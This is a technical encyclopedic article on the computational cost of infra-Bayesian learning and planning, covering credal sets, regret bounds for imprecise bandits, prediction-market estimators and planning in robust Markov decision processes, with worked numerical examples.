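# Computational tractability of infra-Bayesian learning and planning

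## What an infra-Bayesian agent must compute

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their environment completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it within Kosoy's research programme on the learning theory of AI alignment. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a set of hypotheses that each describe the environment completely in probabilistic terms, and it updates its confidence in them as it observes more. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses may fix only some features of the environment, and the agent plans for the worst case over the rest. Most of the theory's learning guarantees put no limit on running time, so a procedure that provably learns may still take too long for a computer to run.

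### Hypotheses that leave things open

Bayesian learning theory relies on realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. When this assumption fails, the agent's predictions may never converge. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in N tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads is (h+1)/(N+2). But the coin actually follows a fixed pattern: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven tosses, five of them heads, the forecaster puts the chance of another head at two-thirds, and the next eight tosses are all tails. The forecaster also favors the wrong side at the start of every later block, and the stretches of bad forecasts keep getting longer.

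One could add the doubling pattern to the forecaster's list, but an agent smaller than its world cannot fill every such gap. It has to store and evaluate its hypotheses with its own memory and time, while the world contains the agent's hardware and everything else, possibly including other agents that model it. Outside contrived cases, a list that an agent can feasibly learn from contains only entries that it can feasibly evaluate, even though a learner need not always simulate a process to learn about it, and the difficulty of learning depends more on the whole list than on any one entry. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of research notes, calls Bayesian agents dogmatic because they are certain from the outset that the environment is computationally simple.

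An agent that drops every assumption has too little to learn from. Kosoy illustrates this with a slot machine that has an arm for every number between 0 and 1, each paying a fixed reward. If the reward is a polynomial of degree at most d in the arm's position, pulling d+1 different arms determines the whole function. If the reward can be any function, a pull gives no information about the other arms, and no strategy is guaranteed to find the best one. A middle option is to give the agent a list of partial hypotheses, each specifying only a polynomial that the reward never falls below. The agent picks the most optimistic lower bound that its pulls have not yet refuted, tries the arm where that bound peaks, and repeats. It aims for the highest reward that any correct bound guarantees. Kosoy expected fast convergence when d is small but had not derived a rate.

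Infra-Bayesianism expresses such partial knowledge through credal sets. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which nature may use, "nature" being shorthand for whatever settles the matters left open. Convexity means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closedness ensures that a worst member exists. The lower expectation of a reward f over a credal set K is the smallest expected reward over the distributions in it:

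E_K[f] = min over P in K of E_P[f].

Suppose arm A of a two-armed bandit gives reward 1 with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.9], and arm B gives reward 1 with probability exactly 0.5. The lower expectations are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the infra-Bayesian agent picks B. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the interval would value A at 0.65 and pick A.

Someone who finds the infra-Bayesian choice too pessimistic might weigh the worst case against the best. Kosoy shows that any such compromise is equivalent to worst-case planning with a different credal set. With equal weights, for instance, A's interval shrinks to [0.65, 0.9] and the agent picks A. The equivalence doesn't reduce computing time, because constructing the new set requires knowing which action is best under the compromise.

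Over many rounds, the agent follows a policy, which assigns an action to every history of actions and observations. An environment assigns a distribution over the next observation to every history and next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine a distribution over whole histories. A crisp causal law takes a set of allowed environments and maps each policy to the credal set over whole histories that those environments generate. ("Crisp" describes hypotheses that can be expressed with credal sets alone, without the theory's more general objects.) In the two-armed machine, A's chance of paying may drift from round to round or react to the agent's past choices, provided it stays between 0.4 and 0.9. Even after a hundred pulls of A that paid, the agent is therefore guaranteed only a 0.4 chance that the next one will pay.

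The agent's hypothesis class is the set of laws it considers. A law H is true if the real environment is among those it allows. The best reward it guarantees is

V(H) = max over policies π of min over P in H(π) of E_P[reward],

and the agent's maximin regret is V(H) minus the reward it obtained. If arm A in fact pays with probability 0.8, an agent that pulls B forever has zero maximin regret, although an informed gambler would have earned 0.3 more per round. Several laws can be true at once, some more informative than others, and a good learner has to do well by all of them. So the standard is lenient only where the agent's hypotheses are vague.

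### Planning and learning

An infra-Bayesian agent has two computational tasks, planning and learning. Planning means finding the best policy for a known hypothesis. Learning means keeping regret low when the agent knows the hypothesis class but not which hypotheses in it are true.

Planning amounts to a game in which the agent picks a policy and nature responds with the least favourable distribution. A single round is easy to solve if the credal set is a polytope, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities or, equivalently, by finitely many corner points. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum lies at a corner, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time. The running time depends on how the set is described, however. Twenty unknown probabilities, each with its own interval, give forty inequalities but more than a million corners. Linear programming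 can work directly from the inequalities, whereas listing the corners quickly becomes infeasible as the number of probabilities grows.

Planning over many rounds is harder because the number of policies grows so quickly. With two actions and two possible observations, five rounds contain 31 decision points and so about two billion deterministic policies, and each further round more than squares the number. A planner can avoid searching them all only if the problem has structure it can use. The standard example is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and for which ordinary planning takes time polynomial in the number of states. Planning can still take too long when a state records many variables, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kosoy describes this as a major impediment to applying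 the theory of reinforcement learning to any realistic scenario, and it arises even when the agent has nothing to learn.

Learning becomes necessary when the agent has a second hypothesis about the two-armed machine, under which A pays with a probability in [0.7, 0.9]. The agent should average at least 0.7 per round if this hypothesis is true, and at least 0.5 otherwise. It can pull A until A's average falls below 0.7 by more than chance would explain, and then switch to B permanently. It earns roughly 0.7 per round or better before the switch and 0.5 afterwards, which is all that the remaining hypothesis guarantees. Under either hypothesis, the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game lengthens. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies achieves this for every law in the class.

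Kosoy has pointed out that for finite classes of episodic hypotheses, where time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next, the existing algorithm Exp3 is enough to prove learnability. Exp3 was designed for choosing among slot machine arms whose payouts an adversary controls. It keeps a weight for each arm and draws arms with probabilities based on the weights. After each payout, it divides the reward by the probability of drawing that arm, which corrects for arms it seldom tries, and multiplies the arm's weight by an exponential function of the result. Over T rounds with N arms, its expected total reward is at most a constant times √(T N ln N) below that of the best single arm.

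To apply Exp3, the agent first computes the best policy for every hypothesis, and then treats following each policy for one episode as an arm. If a hypothesis is true, its best policy guarantees the hypothesis's value in every episode, whatever nature does, so the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that value.

The computation and the number of episodes needed for a given regret bound grow at least in proportion to the number of hypotheses. A hypothesis with n yes-or-no parameters takes n bits to write down, but the class has 2^n members. For n = 20, the agent must solve about a million planning problems and maintain as many weights. Even with the constant in the bound set to 1, it needs about 1.5 billion episodes before the bound on regret per episode drops to a tenth of the maximum reward. The method is thus neither statistically efficient (able to learn from few observations,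 whatever the computing time) nor computationally efficient (able to run in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description). Part of the inefficiency comes from treating the hypotheses as unrelated arms, even though an episode played with one policy may be informative about thousands of others.

Episodes also remove the problem of traps, which are actions that do permanent damage. In other settings, an agent may ruin its prospects before it has learned to avoid traps, and Kosoy notes that no algorithm can then drive regret to zero in general. The natural fallback is to maximise expected reward averaged over the prior, but this is NP-hard as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard. Efficient learning results therefore tend to assume that the agent can recover from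 its mistakes.

### The search for a class in between

Kosoy hopes for feasible algorithms with proven, or at least conjectured, infra-Bayesian regret bounds on a sufficiently rich hypothesis class. She says that even ordinary Bayesian theory has such algorithms only for poor classes, such as MDPs with few states, and that they can be ruled out for some large classes, such as the class of short programs with a fixed polynomial time bound. She expects that some class in between is small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful.

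The standard reason for the upper limit comes from cryptography and is not specific to her work. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed of n bits into a much longer sequence, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Writing a particular seed into the generator gives a short deterministic program, so a class of short, fast programs contains one for each of the 2^n seeds. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. An agent that knew the true program would earn 1 per round. An agent with unlimited computing time comes close to that by listing the seeds that fit the bits so far and predicting by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, so it makes at most n mistakes.

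Learning this class is therefore statistically efficient. But an agent restricted to polynomial time can predict only negligibly better than guessing, because successful prediction would distinguish the sequence from coin tosses, so its regret stays near one half per round. This argument assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which is unproved, though much of modern cryptography depends on it. The argument applies directly to infra-Bayesian classes, since a single distribution is a credal set with one member.

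Kosoy gives a version of this argument and then questions how much it rules out. She observes that a seed, like a password, has no structure to exploit. A regret bound with a penalty exponential in the seed's length would leave room for trying every seed, so the cryptographic argument would not contradict it. Her "bold conjecture" is that such a bound may be computationally feasible for a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs. Her evidence is a theorem that if pseudorandom generators did not exist, one could efficiently compute, in the average case, the length of the shortest fast program for a piece of data. This hints that generators are the only obstacle, though she concedes that the restriction to the average case weakens the evidence a lot.

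Partial hypotheses offer another way around the limit. An agent could replace each intractable hypothesis with a coarser law that is tractable and still true whenever the original is. If an otherwise orderly environment contained a pseudorandom sequence, the agent would make no prediction about the bits and learn the orderly part. It would give up the reward for predicting the bits, which it could not have earned anyway. Researchers still need to find coarse laws that keep enough of the useful structure, and a fast algorithm for learning them.

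Kosoy's optimism is based on a guess about why deep learning works. Relatively simple, general-purpose algorithms solve a wide variety of problems, and she suggests the simplest explanation is that a class both rich and feasible exists, though she has only speculations about what it looks like. The success of neural networks makes it plausible that many real tasks share some learnable structure, but it doesn't provide a description of the class or a regret bound. A network can also succeed on the tasks people give it without any worst-case guarantee.

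Kosoy shows that the general infra-Bayesian framework can encode almost any demand on an agent's long-run reward, including the demand to do at least as well as some fixed policy. She accepts that this generality can be seen as a drawback, and concludes that the remaining work is to prove which classes are learnable and with what sample and computational complexity. In her notes, she writes that an efficient algorithm "probably" exists for small decision processes with credal sets over what happens next, and conjectures that consistency can be checked in polynomial time in one logical language built on affine credal sets.

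Kosoy's most detailed proposal for fast planning concerns ordinary MDPs, without credal sets. It starts from two features of everyday life. Many activities are nearly independent, so a person can plan an exercise routine and a research project separately. Plans also divide by timescale, so someone booking a trip to Paris need not yet think about the escalator at the airport. Kosoy turns these features into a formal language whose basic terms are small MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. One operation places two environments side by side, and another nests fast environments inside a slow one. For each environment, a polytope describes the long-run frequencies with which the agent can visit states and take actions. At the slow level, choosing among the fast level's frequencies counts as a single action.

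A short description in this language can specify an environment with exponentially many states. Planning in that environment still takes time polynomial in the length of the description, provided the rewards at different levels are suitably compatible. Kosoy leaves open how many observations an agent would need to learn such an environment, and whether any polynomial-time algorithm could learn it.

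## Bandits whose arms carry sets of distributions

In a bandit problem, the agent faces the same arms in every round, and only its knowledge carries over. Planning for a known hypothesis only requires finding the arm with the highest lower expectation, so most of the difficulty is in learning. If there are few arms, Exp3 is enough. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis (2024), gives an algorithm for problems with infinitely many arms, provided that a limited number of unknown parameters govern them all.

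### Imprecise bandits

In an imprecise bandit (later papers call it a robust bandit), a hypothesis assigns a fixed credal set over outcomes to every arm. When the agent pulls an arm x, nature draws an outcome y from any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns to x. Nature may switch distributions between rounds. The agent sees y and calculates its reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

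Kosoy illustrates this with a controller that sets the traffic lights at two intersections. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average traffic on the crossing road is an unknown constant, and so is the average total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, because the residents want a constant amount of leisure. But the weather, the films showing or the lights may shift trips between the two destinations in any way. A hypothesis specifies the two constants, and nature controls the split. The controller sees the traffic on all three roads, and its reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time.

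A stochastic bandit has one fixed distribution per arm, so it cannot represent the shifting split. Algorithms for adversarial bandits need either few arms or a reward that varies regularly with the arm. The reward may not vary regularly here, because drivers may change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds some length.

The two constants impose linear equations on the expected outcome, and Kosoy's general class has the same form. A hypothesis is a vector θ in a space of Z dimensions. For each arm x, it imposes W equations F(x, θ, y) = 0 on the mean outcome y, where F is linear in θ and in y. The credal set contains every distribution whose mean satisfies them, which makes it an affine credal set. If K_θ(x) denotes the allowed means and the reward is convex in y, the best reward that θ guarantees is

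V(θ) = max over x of min over y in K_θ(x) of r(x, y).

The restriction to equations excludes some simple cases. If the agent sees only its reward, an equation can fix the mean reward or leave it unconstrained, but cannot restrict the mean to an interval such as [0.4, 0.9]. The credal set for that interval is a polytope but is not affine.

### Learning by optimism

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out and acts on the most favourable one.

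1. Start with a confidence set C that contains every hypothesis.
2. Find the θ in C with the highest V(θ), and the arm that attains this value.
3. Pull that arm repeatedly and track the average outcome. Stop after τ pulls, when some hypothesis in C lies at least 2(Z+1)η/√τ away from the parameter vectors that fit the average exactly. The number η sets the tolerance for noise.
4. Remove every hypothesis that lies more than η/√τ away from those vectors, and return to step 2.

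The average outcome is informative even though nature keeps changing the distribution, because every distribution that nature may pick has a mean satisfying the same equations. The average therefore satisfies them too, apart from noise that shrinks like 1/√τ, so the true hypothesis stays in C with high probability. If the average also fits the optimistic hypothesis, the agent has been earning roughly that hypothesis's value or more, which is at least the value of the true one. If it does not fit, the agent rules out the optimistic hypothesis. Each removal narrows C so much in some direction that the volume of its convex hull falls by at least 13.5 per cent. After about Z² removals, ignoring logarithmic factors, C is too thin in the directions that affect regret to cause much more of it.

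Over T rounds, the expected maximin regret is at most

Õ(R · S⁻¹ · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T + Z² · C_r),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors, C_r is the range of the reward, and R and S describe the geometry of the class. The number of arms does not appear, because the agent only ever pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis.

The thesis also has a better bound for classes with a positive gap g. Suppose the best arm under an optimistic hypothesis is suboptimal under the true one. The gap condition requires the mean outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for this arm to be at least g apart, so pulling it soon shows that the optimistic hypothesis is wrong. Regret then grows like (ln T)/g. Between ten thousand and a hundred million rounds, √T grows a hundredfold while ln T doubles. The other factors get worse, however, with Z⁴ in place of Z².

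### How the geometry affects learning

The parameter S, a generalised sine, measures how steeply the solution set of the equations crosses the boundary of the outcome set. Suppose the possible outcomes fill a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the mean to a line across it. An outcome within ε of the line is within (1/S + 1)ε of the part of the line inside the disc. If the line passes at distance 0.6 from the centre, S is at least 0.8. At distance 0.99, the lower bound on S drops to 0.14, so an outcome within ε of the line may be about 8ε from the part inside the disc. If the line is tangent to the disc, S is zero.

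If the outcome set is a polytope, as it is in every problem with finitely many observable outcomes, the sine of a single credal set is never zero. Fixing the probabilities of k logically independent events gives a sine of at least 1/k, and fixing one conditional probability gives a sine of exactly 1. In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor chooses monthly doses for a patient with three symptoms. Two symptoms follow known formulas with five unknown constants, and the third is unpredictable. In this example, S = 1, R is at most 12, Z = 10 and W = 5.

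R is a generalised condition number that measures how strongly noise in the outcomes affects parameter estimates. If the average outcome is ε away from the solutions of a hypothesis's equations, the hypothesis may be up to Rε away from the parameter vectors that fit the average. Ordinary linear bandits have S = 1 and R at most 2.

Regret must depend on both R and S. The thesis constructs a class with Z = 2 and S = 1 in which R grows with the horizon, and any algorithm's regret is then proportional to T. In another construction, S tends to zero and the equations turn into inequalities that each cut a ball in half. With arms in D dimensions, regret in this limit grows at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.8 for D = 11 and T^0.9 for D = 21. The √T guarantee therefore relies on the affine assumption. General polytope credal sets need inequalities, and a class built from inequalities can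 lose the guarantee even when few parameters describe it.

### The cost of the optimistic choice

IUCB's second step contains three nested optimisations. For a given hypothesis and arm, finding nature's minimum is a convex problem and usually easy. The two maximisations around it are harder, because the set over which nature minimises changes with both θ and x, and the function being maximised can have many local maxima. An exhaustive search with 100 values for each of ten parameters would cover 10²⁰ hypotheses, not counting the search over arms. The third step adds a test after every pull to find the hypothesis in C farthest from a given subspace. This requires maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general.

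The thesis states that its "analysis ignored computational complexity". The journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) adds a high-probability regret bound, but repeats that sentence and leaves open under what conditions IUCB can run efficiently.

Ordinary linear bandits have a similar but simpler optimistic step. The expected reward is the inner product x·θ of the arm x with an unknown vector θ. The algorithm in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) keeps an ellipsoid of plausible vectors around a least-squares estimate of θ and picks the arm with the highest expected reward under any of them. In D dimensions, its regret over T rounds is of order D√T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

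For a given arm, the best vector in an ellipsoid has an explicit formula, so the agent only has to search over arms. This search is easy for a short list of arms but NP-hard for a general polytope. A standard remedy is to replace the ellipsoid with a diamond-shaped set that has 2D corners, two for each of the D dimensions. The agent then solves one linear maximisation over arms per corner, but regret increases by a factor of √D. In an imprecise bandit, the reward a hypothesis predicts for an arm is a minimum over nature's choices, so these shortcuts do not carry over directly.

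### A polynomial-time learner

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a special case. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are both Euclidean balls, the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a system of linear equations relating the arm to the mean outcome. The paper proves that the learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description. The class contains ordinary linear bandits on a ball, so no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

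The definition of efficiency also limits regret to T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the description size, for some fixed α > 0. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too weak, because a learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until enough rounds had passed for its length to be polynomial in T. The definition also allows the running time to grow with 1/S, so an efficient algorithm can still be slow for hypotheses close to tangency.

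The same paper gives a simpler algorithm, with regret of order T^(2/3), that shows how the approach differs from IUCB. The agent keeps a set of arm and outcome combinations that it considers possible, which starts small and grows. A small set is optimistic because it gives nature fewer bad outcomes to choose from. The agent combines each arm x and outcome y into a vector (1, x, y). The true equations confine the mean vectors to a flat subspace, and the agent approximates the relevant part of this subspace with an ellipsoid.

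The agent plays in blocks of n rounds, with one arm per block. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the agent tries that arm. Otherwise it takes the arm with the best worst-case reward. When a block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume, so this happens about log n times, with a factor that depends on the dimensions. In the remaining blocks the agent loses about 1/√n per round. The total loss over T rounds is of order n + T/√n, and n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. For a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds. The agent never has to identify the whole subspace, because directions that nature doesn't use cause no losses.

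Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, and describe that case as "at the boundary of what is tractable". So an efficient version of IUCB for the general problem is unlikely, although other restricted classes may still have efficient learning algorithms.

### Estimating with a prediction market

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a method that does not require linear hypotheses. The method separates estimating what nature will do from deciding how to act on the estimate.

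The decision part depends on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Let M̄ be the current estimate, which predicts a distribution over outcomes for each action a and hence an expected reward f_M̄(a). For a hypothesis M, let V(M) be its guaranteed value and D(M̄(a) → M(a)) the distance from the predicted distribution to the nearest one that M allows. The distance is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The coefficient is

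dec_ε(M̄) = min over p of max over μ of E[V(M) − f_M̄(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

The agent chooses probabilities p for its actions. An imaginary opponent then chooses weights μ, with total at most 1, on hypotheses under which more reward is available than the agent expects to earn, but which the agent's actions would hardly distinguish from the estimate. A small coefficient means the agent can always either earn nearly as much as is available under the plausible hypotheses or gather evidence against them. The word "fuzzy" refers to the weights, since a hypothesis with squared distance 2ε² still counts, at half weight.

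In each round, the algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, obtains an estimate, solves this min-max problem, draws an action from p and passes the outcome to the estimator. It also discards hypotheses whose total distance from the estimates has grown too large. Its regret is at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus a term for overestimated rewards. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

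The term for overestimation has no counterpart in the ordinary theory. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the error measure stays at zero, but the agent keeps expecting reward it doesn't get.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator imitates a prediction market to control both kinds of error. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's odds whenever they conflict with the hypothesis. A pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates reward, and another bettor with uniform predictions prevents division by zero. The estimator sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible,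 so the errors must stay small.

With |H| hypotheses and failure probability δ, the total squared error is at most ln(2|H|/δ). For a class with 20 yes-or-no parameters and δ = 0.01, this is about 19. But the market still needs more than a million bettors and must update each one's wealth in every round. Setting the odds is a convex problem, but it involves every bettor. Choosing an action also takes a lot of computation. For a fixed exchange rate between reward and information, the agent must solve a linear program with one variable per action and one constraint per remaining hypothesis, and it must also search for the right rate.

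For an infinite class, the estimator covers the class with finitely many representative hypotheses and enlarges each one's credal sets slightly so that they include those of its neighbours. In a linear class with Z = 10, S = 1 and R = 2, a spacing of 0.1 requires at most about 10⁴² representatives. The statistical burden remains modest because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 97, but no computer could run the market with that many hypotheses.

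For robust linear bandits with finitely many actions and outcomes, the method reduces the dependence on dimension from Z² to Z. The coefficient and the estimation error each contribute a factor of √Z, giving regret of order Z(1/S + 1)R√(WT) up to logarithms. Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to robust MDPs, but they do not address computational efficiency in either case.

### Storing beliefs as corner points

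*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents a working agent for small problems without states. The agent's beliefs are more general than credal sets. Each belief is a set of triples (μ, λ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset. A triple assigns the value λE_μ[f] + b to a reward function f, and the belief's lower expectation of f is the smallest value that any of its triples assigns. As with a polytope, the agent only needs to store the corner points that can attain the minimum.

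After an observation, the agent restricts each distribution to the histories that remain possible. It adds the expected reward of the excluded histories to the offset, so that later choices stay consistent with the original plan. Suppose a corner point with scale 1 and offset 0 gives heads probability 0.6, and the tails branch is worth 0.5. After heads, 0.6 of the probability mass remains and the offset is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The agent then rescales the whole belief so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Since the update is linear, it creates no new corners.

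Mixing beliefs can produce many corner points. Aryal and colleagues define the weighted mixture of several beliefs as the set of all weighted combinations of their members. If an agent mixes ten hypotheses with two corner points each and stores the result as a single list, the list can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner points. An agent that keeps the ten hypotheses separate gets the same answer with only 20 evaluations, because the minimum of a weighted sum of independent choices is the weighted sum of the separate minima. Linearity also lets the agent update each hypothesis separately, so it can keep them separate after every update.

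The first experiment tests whether the agent behaves like a Bayesian one when its belief has a single corner point. In four two-armed bandits, the two agents' results are identical. In the next experiment, one arm pays with a probability anywhere in [0.3, 0.7] and the other with a probability in [0.4, 0.8], and both probabilities may change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which pays with a probability of at least 0.4. Compared with the better arm in the actual environment, it loses at most 0.3 per round, whereas an agent committed to the first arm can lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents that do worse here have priors concentrated on one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour the second arm.

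Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. A transparent box always holds $1. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switches from two boxes to one at that point and earns the optimal reward. But it knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tests its decision rule and not its learning.

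In a bandit with a trap, the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally incurs a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is better but plans for the worst case over whether the world is risky. When 99 per cent of worlds are risky, its median total regret is 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knows this percentage. A Bayesian agent that wrongly believes only 1 per cent are risky has a median regret of 610. When only 1 per cent are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raises its median regret to 39.6, against 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

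The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and small hypothesis spaces. It also compares policies from a fixed grid, which grows quickly with the number of actions. If action probabilities vary in steps of 0.1, two actions give 11 policies and ten give 92,378. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions and large hypothesis classes to future work, and note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

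## Markov decision processes with sets of transition probabilities

An agent must plan ahead when its actions also change the state in which it makes its next choice. A robust MDP has finitely many states and actions. Each pair of a state s and an action a has a known reward r(s, a) and a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state. The agent sees the state and picks an action, and nature draws the next state from any distribution in T(s, a). Infra-Bayesian texts call this an infra-MDP when they use rewards and a supra-MDP when they use losses.

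For example, a conservation group might manage a local population of Sumatran tigers. Every year the group observes whether the population is extant or extinct, and either runs an anti-poaching programme or spends the money elsewhere. If it runs the programme, the tigers die out within the year with probability 0.06. Otherwise, the risk depends on how well connected the core subpopulations are, which is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey. The group estimates the risk at 0.2 if connectivity is 25 per cent and 0.08 if it is 50 per cent, so it assigns the interval [0.08, 0.2] to the probability of extinction without the programme.

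A small robust MDP can also replace an ordinary MDP with too many states. The agent merges groups of states that give the same rewards, and assigns each merged state the convex hull of its members' distributions. If the large MDP is true, so is the small robust one, and a policy guarantees at least as much reward in the large model as in the small one. But merging can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a machine alternates between a fresh condition, in which it never breaks, and a worn one, in which it breaks with probability 0.2. It survives ten rounds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In the merged model, the probability of breaking can be 0.2 in every round, so the guaranteed chance of survival drops to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

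### Planning backwards

If the number of steps is fixed, the planner starts at the last step and works backwards. Let V_n(s) be the reward that the agent can guarantee from step n onwards in state s, with V equal to zero after the last step. Then

V_n(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in T(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{n+1}(s′) ].

In the tiger example, suppose that each year with living tigers is worth 1 and a year of the programme costs 0.1. In the second-to-last year, the programme guarantees 0.94 − 0.1 = 0.84 for the final year, and doing nothing guarantees 0.80. The group should therefore pay for the programme, which makes living tigers worth 1 + 0.84 = 1.84 at that point. A year earlier, the same calculation gives 0.94 × 1.84 − 0.1 = 1.63 with the programme and 0.8 × 1.84 = 1.47 without it.

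Each state-action pair requires one minimisation over a credal set. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with probabilities in [0.2, 0.6], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4]. The lower limits add up to 0.5, and the expected value is lowest when the remaining 0.5 goes to the lowest-valued states first. The state worth 0 gets 0.3, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.4, and the state worth 0.5 gets the other 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the minimum expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.

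When each transition probability is only known to lie in an interval, the planner can minimise the expected value by sorting the next states by value. For a general polytope given by inequalities, the minimisation is a linear program, so the planner never has to list the corners. With 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, the polytope has 184,756 corners. A problem with ten states, four actions and a hundred steps needs 4,000 linear programs, one for each combination of state, action and step.

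Many problems have no last step, so planners usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Some optimal policy then depends only on the current state, and robust policy iteration finds it. The planner computes the worst-case value of its current policy, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats until the policy stops improving. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, showed that the evaluation step reduces to one linear program of polynomial size when inequalities describe the credal sets. Robust policy iteration therefore runs in polynomial time for any fixed γ.

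The number of updates stays small because the planner permanently eliminates bad actions. Let m be the smallest number with γᵐ < (1−γ)/2, and let g be the value lost by choosing the current policy's worst action in its state and playing optimally afterwards. The policy's total shortfall is at most g/(1−γ). Each update multiplies this bound by γ, so after m updates the shortfall is below g/2. A policy that still used the action would fall short by at least g, so the action never returns. With S states and A actions in each, the planner can eliminate at most S(A−1) actions, so it needs at most S(A−1)m updates. For ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is 870 updates, compared with about a million deterministic policies. At γ = 0.99, it is 15,840.

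This count comes from *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026). An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states, actions and constraints, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) had proved that such an algorithm exists at fixed γ for credal sets that let every probability deviate from a central value by up to a set amount. Zhong and Ye extended this result to general intervals and to several other kinds of ball around a central distribution.

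For arbitrary polytopes, Zhong and Ye could only give a conditional answer. They wrote the successive steps of policy iteration into a single linear program whose solutions are exactly the optimal values and policies, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would give one for robust MDPs at fixed γ. They also showed that every linear program can be turned into a robust MDP, so the general problem was no easier than finding such an algorithm for linear programming, which was a famous open question. OpenAI found one in November 2026, solving what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Combined with Zhong and Ye's construction, the algorithm settles the case of fixed γ for all polytopes given by inequalities.

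### Nature as an opponent

The bounds above grow with m, which is a problem if γ is part of the input. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about fifty binary digits to write, but it makes m more than 10¹⁶. Ordinary MDPs avoid this because a single small linear program gives their optimal values for any γ. Its constraints require the value of a state to be at least the yield of each action. In a robust MDP, the yield of an action is a minimum over the credal set, so the unknown probabilities multiply the unknown values and the constraints are no longer linear.

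A robust MDP is a two-player zero-sum stochastic game between the agent and nature. The agent picks an action, nature sees it and picks a distribution from the corresponding credal set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. If the credal sets are polytopes, nature needs only their vertices, so it has finitely many moves. Conversely, one can convert a turn-based game into a robust MDP by replacing each of the opponent's states with a state that has a single action, whose credal set is the convex hull of the next-state distributions the opponent can choose from.

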